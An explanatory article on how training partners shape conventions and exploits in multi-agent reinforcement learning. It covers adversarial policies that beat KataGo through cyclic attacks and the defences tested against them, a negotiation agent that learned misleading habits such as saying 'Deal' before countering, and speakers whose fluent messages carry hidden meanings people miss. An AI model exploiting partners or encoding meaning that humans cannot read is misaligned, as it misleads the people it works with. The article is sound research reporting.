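# How the choice of training partner shapes the conventions and exploits agents learn

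## How a training partner shapes what an agent learns

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that observes its surroundings and acts on them, learns by trial and error. The agent receives numerical rewards for its actions, and the training algorithm makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. Training produces a policy, the rule the agent uses to choose actions based on what it has observed. The return is the sum of the rewards over one game or episode, and training aims to find a policy with a high expected return.

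In many tasks, an agent's reward also depends on what someone else does. A Go player faces an opponent, a cook in a shared kitchen works around a colleague, and a chat assistant answers a user. Training can take millions of games, far more than people would play, so developers usually have a second program take the other role. This program is called the training partner, whether it is an opponent or a teammate. The agent adapts to its partner just as it adapts to the rules of the game, because both affect its reward.

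MacQueen and Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, point out that a strategy that did well in training may do badly afterwards, because the agents it then meets may behave very differently from those it trained with. Even two agents trained with the same algorithm, differing only in the random seed (the number that starts the computer's random choices), can do much worse with each other than with their own training partners.

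### Conventions and partner exploits

A convention is a shared way of acting that works because both sides follow it, though another way would have worked as well. Driving on the right is the usual example. *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) adds the example of a common language. Two English speakers can cooperate on a task, and so can two French speakers, but a mixed pair may fail. The paper formally defines a convention as a set of policies, any two of which earn a high return together. Some policies can follow several conventions, so the sets can overlap. Some conventions also bring higher returns than others.

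A partner exploit is behaviour that scores well only because of a quirk or weakness of one particular partner. For example, an agent that learns rock-paper-scissors against a program that always plays rock will learn to always play paper. It will win every round against that program but lose every round to anyone who plays scissors. Unlike a convention, which a newcomer can learn and join in, always playing paper wins only while the opponent plays rock.

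Conventions and exploits both bring high returns in training, so we cannot tell from the return which of them an agent has learned. There are also conventions that people could not pick up. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) mentions agents for the cooperative card game Hanabi that learned to give the hint "red" or "yellow" to signal that the newest card was playable. The code worked between the agents, but a human teammate could not have guessed it.

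### One game with four kinds of partner

The opening example in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) is a game small enough to work through by hand. Two players simultaneously choose one of three actions, and both receive the number in the matching cell of a payoff table.

| | Partner plays 1 | Partner plays 2 | Partner plays 3 |
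|---|---|---|---|
| Agent plays 1 | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| Agent plays 2 | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| Agent plays 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Actions 1 and 2 earn a high reward if the partner picks the same action and a low one if the partner picks the other. Action 3 is safe.

A frozen partner is one whose policy does not change while the agent trains. Suppose it always plays action 2. The agent's three actions then return −2, 2 and 1, so the agent learns action 2. This is its best response, the policy that scores highest against a given partner or mix of partners. Garrido-Merchán (2026) explains in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that when the other players' policies are fixed, an agent can treat those players as part of its environment and use ordinary single-agent methods. This approach fails when everyone is learning at once. Training with a frozen partner also limits the agent's experience to that partner.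 If it then plays action 2 with a partner that plays action 1, it earns −2.

In self-play, the partner is a copy of the agent or a co-learner that adapts at the same time. The pair earns the highest possible return, 2, if both play action 1 or both play action 2. Which of these they learn depends on chance. As one player plays action 1 more often, action 1 becomes more rewarding for the other, so both come to favour it. Garrido-Merchán observes that a shared-reward game looks like a single decision problem in which one planner picks both actions, and that this view gives the right optimal return but leaves out which optimum each player will choose. A planner who directs both players doesn't need that information, but agents from separate runs do, because they earn −2 together if one run settled on action 1 and the other on action 2.

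A partner population is a set of different policies from which the training procedure draws partners. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) describes exposure to a diverse population as a dominant way of preparing agents for unfamiliar teammates. The agent learns a best response to the mix, which Sriraman and colleagues write as

π* = arg max over π of E[ J(π, π′) ], with π′ drawn at random from the population,

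where J(π, π′) is the expected return when policy π plays with policy π′. Let a share p of the population play action 1 and the rest play action 2. Action 1 then returns 2p − 2(1 − p) = 4p − 2, action 2 returns 2 − 4p, and action 3 returns 1 whatever the partner does.

| Share playing action 1 | Return of action 1 | Return of action 2 | Return of action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 60% | 0.4 | −0.4 | 1 |
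| 75% | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 80% | 1.2 | −1.2 | 1 |
| 100% | 2 | −2 | 1 |

When partners are evenly split between actions 1 and 2, the safe action is best and earns the agent 1. Action 1 becomes better only when p exceeds 0.75, meaning that action-1 players outnumber action-2 players by more than three to one. Adding partners who play action 3 does not change this required ratio, because every action earns 1 with them.

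A population can therefore contain both conventions and still produce an agent that follows only one. If eight self-play runs settle on action 1 and two on action 2, p is 0.8 and the agent learns action 1. Sriraman and colleagues note that reinforcement learning may produce such lopsided populations, and that people's preferences may be quite different. They propose first drawing a convention, with each equally likely, and then drawing a policy that follows it. In the example, this lowers p to 0.5 and makes the safe action best. They assume that a future partner is equally likely to follow any convention. If 80% of real partners play action 1, the rebalanced agent scores 0.2 less per game than one that plays action 1.

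A human model is a policy built to imitate people and used as a partner in training. Developers often make one by behavioural cloning, which uses supervised learning to train a policy to predict actions recorded from people. Strouse, McKee and colleagues, in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), call training with such a clone "behavioral cloning play". Carroll and colleagues placed their finished model inside the environment and treated its choices as part of the game's dynamics, so the model was in effect a frozen partner with human habits.

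The result depends on how closely the model matches people. Suppose the model chooses action 1 in 80% of cases, but only 60% of real people do. The agent learns action 1 because it returns 1.2 in training, but with people it returns only 0.4, while the safe action would have returned 1. The opposite error loses less. If the model's share is 60% and the true share is 80%, the agent plays safe and earns 1 instead of 1.2. If the model's share is 95% and the true share is 80%, the agent loses nothing, since action 1 is best either way. To measure such losses, Carroll and colleagues trained another agent directly with their human proxy, an imitation of people reserved for testing, and used its score as a "gold standard". In the first example, the gold standard is 1 and the loss is 0.6.

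They also warn that a cloned model makes errors in situations outside its data, and that reinforcement learning will exploit those errors. An agent that benefits from these errors has learned a partner exploit, even though its partner was trained on human data.

### Self-play score and cross-play score

Researchers detect arbitrary conventions by swapping partners after training. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, set out the usual formulas for two players. A training run A produces two policies, A₁ for the first seat and A₂ for the second. The self-play score is the expected return of the pair that trained together:

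SP(A) = J(A₁, A₂)

The cross-play score pairs agents from separate runs A and B, and averages over the two ways of seating them:

XP(A, B) = ½ [ J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂) ]

If researchers run an algorithm S times with different seeds, the averages are

mean SP = (1/S) Σ SP(i), over all runs i

mean XP = 1/(S(S − 1)) Σ XP(i, j), over all i and j with i ≠ j

The gap between self-play and cross-play is the difference between the two means. A large gap indicates that the agents rely on conventions that arose by accident during training.

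If two runs of the three-action game choose different actions, each scores 2 in self-play and they score −2 in cross-play, a gap of 4. If ten runs split evenly between those two actions, each run earns 2 with four of the others and −2 with five, so the mean cross-play score is −2/9, or about −0.22. As the number of runs grows, the mean approaches 0, the value Forkel and colleagues give for a large population. This mean hides the fact that every pair earns either 2 or −2. Wolski and colleagues found a similar pattern in the Yokai Learning Environment, a cooperative benchmark. Cross-play scores there clustered around several values, so a handful of seeds could miss some of them.

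A small gap does not guarantee a good agent. Two runs that both settled on action 3 have no gap, but they earn half of what a shared convention would bring. Agents that never learned the game can also have no gap. Before comparing their 22 implementations, Wolski and colleagues therefore excluded 11 whose self-play scores were too low.

### Why self-play suits two-player zero-sum games

Self-play became known for its success in chess, Go and poker. The two-player versions of these games are zero-sum, meaning one side's gain is the other's loss, and self-play's success in them has a mathematical basis. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy is also a maxmin policy, which means it has the best possible worst case. If self-play reaches equilibrium, the agent's expected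 score is therefore at least the equilibrium's value against any opponent. In a balanced game, this means that the agent will not lose in expectation, as Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. For instance, a rock-paper-scissors player who chooses each move at random with equal probability breaks even on average against any opponent.

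Arbitrary habits do no harm in such games. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, point out that all optimal policies are interchangeable there, at least against optimal opponents. Two self-play runs can produce different optimal policies that still get the expected result when played against each other. Optimal policies are not interchangeable in the three-action game, where action 1 and action 2 belong to different optimal pairs and give the worst payoff in the table when played together.

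The guarantee holds only if training reaches the equilibrium. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, warns that in games with hidden information, self-play can cycle between strategies and leave an agent that is easy to exploit. For example, if each new version of a rock-paper-scissors player learns only to beat the last one, it will switch from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Methods with convergence proofs avoid this problem by averaging. One such method is Hedge, an algorithm that Bakhtin and colleagues use for planning, whose proof applies to the average policy over all iterations. In the rock-paper-scissors example, the average over a full cycle is the equilibrium.

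The game must also have only two sides. MacQueen and Wright describe a three-player game in which every gain is still someone else's loss. Players 1 and 2 can each attack the other or attack player 0, who can defend or relax. If players 1 and 2 attack each other, player 0 can relax safely, and no player gains by changing strategy alone, so this is an equilibrium. If players 1 and 2 both attack player 0 instead, player 0 loses to both by continuing to relax. Agents trained by self-play have nonetheless beaten professionals at multiplayer poker. MacQueen and Wright suggest that self-play does well there because the part of the game reached in training is close to a collection of two-player contests, for which they can prove a bound on the loss.

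Shared rewards remove the guarantee altogether, as Carroll and colleagues illustrate with two small game trees. In each tree the agent goes left or right, and then a human does the same. In the zero-sum tree, the human wants the agent's reward to be low. The agent goes right because it will get 3 even if the human makes the best reply, which is left, and that is more than it expects on the other side. If the human goes right by mistake, the agent gets 7. In the shared-reward tree, both want a high reward. The agent goes left because the pair will earn 8 if the human then goes right. If the human goes left by mistake, they earn 1, the lowest reward in the tree.

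In both trees, the agent assumes the human will play optimally. An optimal human is the worst possible partner for the agent in the zero-sum tree, so a human mistake never leaves the agent worse off. In the shared-reward tree, an optimal human is the best possible partner, and any departure from optimal play can lower the agent's return but not raise it. MacQueen and Wright measure this exposure as vulnerability, the return in training minus the worst return with any new partner under consideration. An equilibrium policy in a two-player zero-sum game has a vulnerability of 0. In the three-action game, a self-play agent that plays action 1 has a vulnerability of 2 − (−2) = 4, and one that plays action 3 has a vulnerability of 0.

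Self-play can fail even when the human partner makes no mistakes. In an example from Treutlein and colleagues, robots avoid collisions by swerving left or right. Each self-play run picks a side at random, so robots from different runs crash half the time, even though each follows a good rule. According to Bakhtin and colleagues, more computing power does not help, because a complex game can have arbitrarily many conventions and people use only a few of them. For example, a self-play agent that starts from scratch in a game with free conversation would almost certainly not end up speaking English.

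Some self-play agents have nevertheless done well in teams with people in the video games Dota and Capture the Flag. Carroll and colleagues suspect that the agents' individual skill may explain this, with coordination adding little. A team's score alone cannot show whether they are right, because it reflects both skill and coordination.

### Zero-shot coordination and ad hoc teamwork

Which strangers an agent should be ready for is a separate choice, and researchers have made it in two ways.

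Zero-shot coordination is the problem of designing a training method that lets independently trained agents cooperate the first time they meet. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) introduced the problem in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, using the example of several firms whose self-driving cars must deal with one another in unforeseen traffic. The firms can agree beforehand on a learning method, but not on the behaviour it produces.

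Ad hoc teamwork is the problem of cooperating with teammates of unknown origin on first meeting. *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2010) presents the challenge as building a single agent that can do this, when its teammates may be old programs that can no longer be changed. The proposed test is to pick a competent team at random, replace one member with the candidate agent, and record the team's score. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) lists the assumptions behind the problem: the agent has had no chance to coordinate beforehand, it does not control its teammates' policies, and everyone shares an objective.

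Ad hoc teamwork and zero-shot coordination can have different solutions. Treutlein and colleagues show this with a game from Hu and colleagues in which two players, unable to talk, each pull one of ten levers. If both pull the same lever, they earn 1 for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. If they pull different levers, they earn nothing. Each self-play run settles on one of the nine levers worth 1. An ad hoc agent trained to play with agents from many such runs can do no better than pull one of those nine at random, which matches its partner one time in nine. It would earn nothing by pulling the 0.9 lever, since no self-play agent pulls it. In zero-shot coordination, agents should pull the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that separate training runs can single out when the levers have no names. Two agents that do this earn 0.9 every time. Other-Play, the altered form of self-play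 that Hu and colleagues propose, finds this solution.

The condition about names rules out much of what people rely on to coordinate. People asked where to meet a friend they have lost in New York City use shared knowledge of the city, and players who see three numbered actions might favour action 1 because it comes first. If more than three quarters of them did, an agent that will play with people should choose action 1, but a method that ignores labels would still choose action 3. Sriraman and colleagues object to zero-shot coordination on similar grounds, arguing that people often settle on conventions based on personal context and past dealings, even where a neutral solution exists.

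Researchers distinguish zero-shot coordination from ad hoc teamwork in different ways. Mirsky and colleagues class zero-shot coordination as the special case of ad hoc teamwork in which all agents have identical rewards. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) instead distinguish them by whether partners must come from the same training algorithm, as in zero-shot coordination, or may come from any, as in ad hoc teamwork. Treutlein and colleagues argue that designers using the same algorithm should share only high-level ideas, and not code, parameters or seeds, because a shared program could introduce an arbitrary choice. Most experiments, however, vary only the seed. Wolski and colleagues tested whether this matters by varying the code-level details of Other-Play in Yokai. The mean cross-play score was 4.89 within an implementation and 4.85 between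 implementations, so varying only the seed seems sound for that method in that game.

Ad hoc teamwork and zero-shot coordination also differ in how much time the agent has to learn. Hu and colleagues describe agents in ad hoc teamwork as typically learning about their teammates during the encounter, while zero-shot coordination in its pure form leaves no time to update a policy. Time to learn can improve the score considerably. Suppose the agent plays ten rounds of the three-action game with a partner who picked action 1 or action 2 at the start and never changes. An agent that plays safe once, watches and then matches the partner scores 1 + 9 × 2 = 19. One that plays safe throughout scores 10. One that guesses in the first round and then matches scores 20 or 16, an average of 18 if both actions are equally common. To score 19, the agent has to see the partner's action, because the safe action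 gives a reward of 1 in either case and so doesn't reveal what the partner chose.

Stone and colleagues write that an agent with a fixed teammate should simply learn the teammate's strategy and play the best response, but that the analysis can become intricate if the teammate adapts too. If two agents each copy the other's last move and start on actions 1 and 2, they swap actions every round and earn −20 over ten rounds. If both start with the safe action, they keep choosing it and earn 10, half of what they would earn with either convention. Sriraman and colleagues trace this kind of failure to the usual training population, in which each partner sticks to one convention, so the agent learns to always follow and never lead. They add partners that can adapt to some conventions but not others, so the agent has to find out during play whether to follow its partner or steer it towards something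 better.

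## Go: attackers trained against a frozen opponent

Go is a two-player zero-sum game, the kind that suits self-play best. Players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures a group of enemy stones by filling all its liberties, which are the empty points next to it. The game ends when both players pass, and whoever controls more of the board wins.

KataGo, which the programmer David Wu published in 2019, was the strongest open-source Go program when researchers began attacking it. Its neural network takes a board position and outputs probabilities for the next move and each side's chance of winning. Monte Carlo tree search then explores the promising moves and uses the network to evaluate the resulting positions. In *David Wu on Building KataGo*, an interview that Go Magic published in March 2026, Wu describes training as a loop. The program plays many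 games against itself using search, and the network learns to predict the moves that the search chose and the eventual winner. The improved network then makes the next round of search stronger.

### Training the attacker

An adversarial policy wins by making a particular opponent play badly, using only legal moves. Researchers had already found such policies against simulated humanoids, but those players were below human level, so their failures might have come from a lack of skill. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) tested whether a far stronger player would also be vulnerable. They froze KataGo and trained an attacker program to beat it. The attacker could submit any position to KataGo's network and read the output, but could not see its weights. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has at least this much access.

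The attacker's network started from random weights and learned from games against the frozen KataGo. Wang and colleagues trained it only on its own turns because they wanted it to beat KataGo, not imitate it.

The attacker's search also differed from the search used in self-play, where a program can predict its opponent's replies with its own network because the opponent is a copy of itself. At positions in the search where it was KataGo's turn, the attacker instead sampled a move from the output of KataGo's network. This models KataGo exactly when it plays without search, but underestimates it when it searches. A more accurate version ran KataGo's full search at each of those positions, but this took far more compute and the main attack didn't need it.

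A network with random weights loses almost every game against KataGo, so the attacker first faced an early, weaker version. When its win rate passed a threshold, it moved on to a later version, and eventually to the latest one with more and more search.

Training the first attacker took 0.13% as much computing power as training KataGo. The attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search by getting it to pass too early. KataGo passed while stray enemy stones remained in its territory, and under the computer rules it had trained with, that territory did not count. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 test games. They trained a second attacker against this patched version, and it exploited a different weakness.

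Training the second attacker took the equivalent of about 2,223 days on a single V100 graphics processor, or 14% of the computing that Wang and colleagues estimate was used to train KataGo. The attacker's results depended on how many visits KataGo used, which is roughly the number of positions it examined before each move. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
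|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

More search helps KataGo, but ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

These figures also give a minimum for KataGo's exploitability, which is how much a best response earns above the value of the game. If the players take black and white equally often, that value is a 50% win rate. KataGo won 2.7% of games at 4,096 visits, so its exploitability is at least about 47 percentage points, and it could be higher because a better attacker may exist.

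### The cyclic weakness

According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the second attacker first places a small group of stones, which KataGo surrounds with a ring of its own stones. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo has many chances to save the ring by capturing the small group inside first. But KataGo's network typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

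Wang and colleagues tested the attacker, without further training, on two other superhuman programs. It won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but the attacker's search was still predicting KataGo's moves, so it often mispredicted its opponents' replies.

People transferred the attack far more successfully. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author described in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) as an amateur player, learned the method from the attacker's game records. Playing without computer help on a public server, Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine handicap stones, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other players have since used cyclic attacks against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt. The exploit therefore relies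 on an error that many Go programs share.

### Losing to amateurs

The attackers beat KataGo by exploiting its weaknesses, not by being stronger at Go overall. Wang and colleagues checked this by having people play against an attacker, including for a month on a public server. Both attackers lost to human amateurs, and even novices could beat the second one. The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats human professionals, and amateurs beat the attacker, so the results form a cycle like rock-paper-scissors.

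Earlier researchers had argued that such cycles become rarer in real games as players improve. On that view, a program as strong as KataGo should have lost only to stronger players. The attacker gained nothing from searching beyond 600 visits, which suggests that its strategy does not depend on looking further ahead than its opponent.

### Three defences

Wu began patching the weakness in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions typical of the cyclic attack. By May 2023 the original attacker had lost all 50 test games to a new version that used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against patched versions, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

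Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence after more training, along with two others. For each defence, they froze the defended program and trained new attackers against it.

| Defence | Defender's visits | New attacker's win rate | Attacker's compute as share of defender's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built positions, December 2023 | 512 | 91% | 6% |
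| Hand-built positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Hand-built positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Iterated adversarial training | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Iterated adversarial training | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The hand-built positions stopped the original attacker completely. Two of the three successful attacks on this defence still used rings, in altered shapes. The third, the "gift" attack with the 91% win rate, was new. In it, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, expecting to capture one back. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, and a group of the attacker's stones that had seemed dead survives. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about these experiments, a KataGo developer noted that this rule rarely affects which move is right. When the developer changed the rule, the network's predictions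 in these positions did not change.

In each round of iterated adversarial training, KataGo played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The attacker then trained against a frozen copy of KataGo. After nine rounds, the defended program beat all earlier attackers in the series when it had enough search, but the ninth attacker won 42% of games even at 65,536 visits. A separately trained attacker, which had never faced the intermediate versions, won 81% at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The defence therefore made some attacks much harder. It also seems to have weakened KataGo's ordinary play, since the final version lost 66% of its games against the original when both used 4,096 visits.

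Changing the architecture tested one explanation for the weakness. KataGo used a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbouring areas. *Go Has Been Un-solved* recounts Wu's suggestion that the network counts liberties by a method that works when stones branch like a tree but fails when they form a loop. Tseng and colleagues replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly, and trained it by self-play to about top-human level. Their cyclic attacker still won 78% of games. That attacker had used over four times as much computing power as the transformer, so the result doesn't show that the attack needs little computing power. But even the original attacker, which had never played against a transformer in training, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits, so convolution alone cannot explain the weakness.

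### Results from 2025 and 2026

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, alternated convolutional and transformer layers, and their network resisted the original cyclic attacker better than a purely convolutional one. They tested it from 24 recorded openings that already contained a ring, playing each one 30 times. The attacker succeeded in 23.91% of games, compared with 70.44% against the convolutional network. However, they did not train a new attacker against the mixed network, and new attackers broke the earlier defences.

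KataGo has since moved to transformers. AI Sensei's *Transformers Are Here* announces the change and describes stronger analysis with fewer misreadings of complicated fights, but it gives no results against cyclic attacks. Playing better on average is weak evidence of robustness, since KataGo was already far stronger than any human when the first attackers beat it.

In the March 2026 interview, Wu said that, thanks to added examples, KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the positions it previously got wrong. But Wu called the research problem unsolved, because some combination of ring size, liberties and neighbouring groups can still cause an error.

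### Why self-play left the weakness in place

The proofs that self-play reaches an equilibrium apply to idealised procedures, such as one in which each player repeatedly computes an exact best response to the average of the opponent's past play. KataGo instead trains a neural network on a finite sample of games. Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, so the network has to generalise to nearly all of them from the positions in that sample.

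According to the KataGo developer, rings are rare in self-play, so the network gets too little data to learn them well. If a ring decides one self-play game in 10,000, learning to judge rings correctly could change the result of at most one game in 10,000, so training does little to correct the error. An attacker that can steer every game towards a ring gains from the same error almost every time. A copy of KataGo is unlikely to steer games this way, because it also misjudges rings and so does not rate the attack as promising. Tseng and colleagues similarly suspect that playing only an opponent with identical strength and reasoning discourages exploration.

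But self-play may not be the whole cause. Ju and colleagues trained both their Go networks on a million human games, and the convolutional one still lost most of its games from the ring openings. Any training data in which rings are rare may leave the same weakness.

Training on more examples has not removed the weakness either, because the network does not generalise well from one kind of ring to another. All nine attackers from iterated training used rings. The differences between them hardly matter to a person, who can defend against each by capturing the inside group in time. The KataGo developer expects any one attacker to find one or two of the many errors and then stop exploring. In the iterated experiment, finding new attacks also took 18 times as much computing power as training the defences.

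Tseng and colleagues suggest training with a population of strategies as an alternative. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* reports a related test, in which a new opponent trains against each frozen policy until the opponent stops improving. Policies from two population methods were harder to exploit than a policy from single-player training. The single-player policy had not learned by self-play, so the test does not show whether training with a population would have protected KataGo.

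Frozen opponents can still be useful in training if they are not the only ones. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a poker agent meant to profit from weak players. The agent trains against hand-made flawed opponents with fixed policies, and against a league of other agents and past versions of itself. Without that variety, it could end up like the Go attacker, which beats its target but loses to novices.

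### From opponents to teammates

The Go attacker benefits from KataGo's mistakes. When an agent and its partner share a reward, the partner's mistakes usually hurt both of them, so the agent has no reason to provoke them. But the agent can still come to rely on quirks that other partners lack. A frozen model of human behavior, or a simulated user, can have such quirks even if it predicts people well on average, just as KataGo had a serious weakness despite its excellent average play.

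We can learn little about conventions from the attack, because Go opponents do not need them. The attack also gives no reason to expect cooperative self-play to be safer. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) points out that zero-sum self-play rewards each copy for finding the other's weaknesses, while cooperative self-play rewards it for avoiding them. The weaknesses that partners avoid in training remain, and an unfamiliar partner can still run into them.

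Developers cannot find these weaknesses just by training an attacker as in Go, because an attacker rewarded for a teammate's low score can refuse to cooperate. Lauffer and colleagues illustrate this with a small game in which the second player has an action, E, that gives the first player −1 whatever the first player does. The attacker always plays E, so the first player learns nothing useful. They therefore require the attacker's policy to be a best response to at least one possible partner, which rules out E. The first player then learns to choose between its two actions with equal probability, which guarantees it an expected reward of at least 0.5 with any partner who meets the same requirement. People may not meet it, because someone who makes mistakes may not be playing a best response to any partner.

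## Language games: speakers trained together drift from human language

Two programs that talk only to each other don't particularly need to follow the conventions of human language. Developers usually pretrain them on human text, so their first messages are readable, and then switch to reinforcement learning with a reward that depends only on completing a task. A message then earns the same reward whatever it would mean to a person, as long as the partner reacts correctly. Messages often become ungrammatical or stop meaning what people take them to mean, a change called language drift.

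### A negotiator trained with a fixed partner

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) avoided drift from human language by freezing one of the two agents. In their game, two players divide five to seven items (books, hats and balls). Each player knows their own values for the items, which total 10 points, but not the other player's. The players chat in English, then separately enter the deal they believe they made. If the entries conflict, or if the players give up, both score 0.

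Lewis and colleagues collected 5,808 negotiations between crowd workers and trained a neural network to imitate them. The network wrote fluent English but compromised too readily. The researchers then trained a copy by reinforcement learning in 4,086 simulated conversations with the imitation model. They kept the imitation model fixed because the agents' language had drifted from human language when both were updated. After every four reinforcement learning updates, they also made one update on human dialogues. Some versions of the agent planned ahead by drafting ten messages before each turn, simulating five continuations of each, and sending the message with the highest expected score.

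| Agent | Score against the fixed model | Score against people | Deals reached with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 | 4.7 | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 4.3 | 67.3% |
| Planning | 7.3 | 5.2 | 72.1% |
| Both | 8.3 | 4.6 | 57.2% |

Keeping the partner model fixed kept the English usable. All four agents could negotiate with people, few of whom seemed to realise they were talking to a machine. Reinforcement learning raised the agent's score against the fixed model by 1.7 points but lowered its score against people by 0.4. The agents that learned or planned for reward tended to rephrase the same demand every turn, which worked better on the fixed model than on people, who often preferred no deal to giving in. The agent that combined learning and planning also opened messages with "Deal" or "I agree" and then made a counter-offer. Lewis and colleagues suggest it did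 so because such phrases usually came near the end of the human dialogues, where further haggling was rare.

These habits are partner exploits, though milder than the attacks on KataGo. They did win better terms from people who completed a deal. In those deals, the agent with both methods averaged 8.0 points and its human partners averaged 7.1. A developer who trains an assistant with a user simulator, a language model that plays the human side of a conversation, runs a similar risk.

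### Structural, semantic and pragmatic drift

*Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) examines what happens when both agents learn. The speaker and listener see the same two cartoon scenes, but only the speaker knows which is the target. The speaker sends a message, and both agents earn a reward if the listener picks the target. The researchers distinguish three kinds of drift.

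Structural drift is a loss of grammar and fluency. After training on reward alone, one pretrained speaker described a camping scene as "it is camping camping" and kept repeating "camping".

Semantic drift is a change in what words refer to. Another speaker wrote the grammatical sentence "the tent is in the tree" about a tent on the ground, because it had come to use "tree" for the ground.

Pragmatic drift is harder to notice, because the message can be fluent and true. In one test, the speaker sent "Mike has a hat". Mike had a hat in both scenes, so a person could only guess, but the trained listener picked the right scene. The two agents had given the sentence an extra meaning, perhaps that the hat was yellow or that the picture was darker.

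To isolate pragmatic drift, Lazaridou and colleagues restricted a speaker to captions that people had written for the target. This ruled out bad grammar and false descriptions, so checking the text alone would have revealed no problem. When reward changed only how the speaker chose among the captions, the trained listener identified the target 88% of the time and people did so 92% of the time. When reward also changed the networks that both agents used to process images, the listener's accuracy rose to 96% and people's accuracy fell to 88%.

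### Remedies tested in a translation game

In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) designed a game in which drift is easy to measure. One agent translates a French sentence into English, and a second translates that English into German. The first agent's reward is the log-probability that the second assigns to the correct German sentence, so the reward doesn't directly measure the quality of the English. The data include a reference English translation of each sentence, and the researchers compare the agent's English with it using BLEU, which scores overlap from 0 to 100.

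Joint training raised the German score by 8 points and cut the English score by more than half. In one run, the first agent used "punk" in 15 of 35 sentences where the reference had "child", although no training text had used "punk" in that sense. The second agent translated "punk" as "Kind", the German word for child.

Lee and colleagues added two terms to the reward. The first is the probability of the message under a language model, which favours fluent English. In their example, that term alone would reward "democracy is a political system" as a message about two elephants and a lion. The second term, visual grounding, ties the message to its subject. The French sentences are captions of photographs, and a separately trained model scores how well the English message fits the photograph.

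Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, presented a method for countering drift without photographs. The method first copies the current speaker, called the student, to make a teacher. The teacher trains with the listener on the task for 4,000 steps, during which its English may begin to drift. It then translates a set of sentences, and the student trains for only 200 steps to imitate those translations. Finally, the listener adjusts to the new student for 300 steps, and the cycle repeats.

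The method borrows from research on how languages change as each generation learns from the one before. A learner with limited practice tends to pick up regular patterns and miss irregular ones, so the student should learn the teacher's task skills without most of the teacher's oddities. In most cycles, a language model assigned a higher probability to the student's English than to the teacher's.

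| Experiment | Method | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Before joint training | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| Lee and colleagues | First agent frozen | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Lee and colleagues | Joint training | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| Lee and colleagues | Joint training with both added rewards | 26.2 | 27.9 |
| Lu and colleagues | Before joint training | 29.4 | 15.7 |
| Lu and colleagues | First agent frozen | 29.4 | 22.0 |
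| Lu and colleagues | Joint training | 14.5 | 27.1 |
| Lu and colleagues | Joint training with human translations mixed in | 29.7 | 27.4 |
| Lu and colleagues | Seeded iterated learning | 29.4 | 28.3 |

Freezing the first agent protects the English but gives up part of the gain in German. The other remedies keep the English close to its original level and improve the German more than unrestricted joint training does, so keeping the messages readable did not reduce performance here. However, the result for added rewards depends on suitable data. The figure in the table is for a language model trained on image captions, and with one trained on Wikipedia text, the English score was 23.7.

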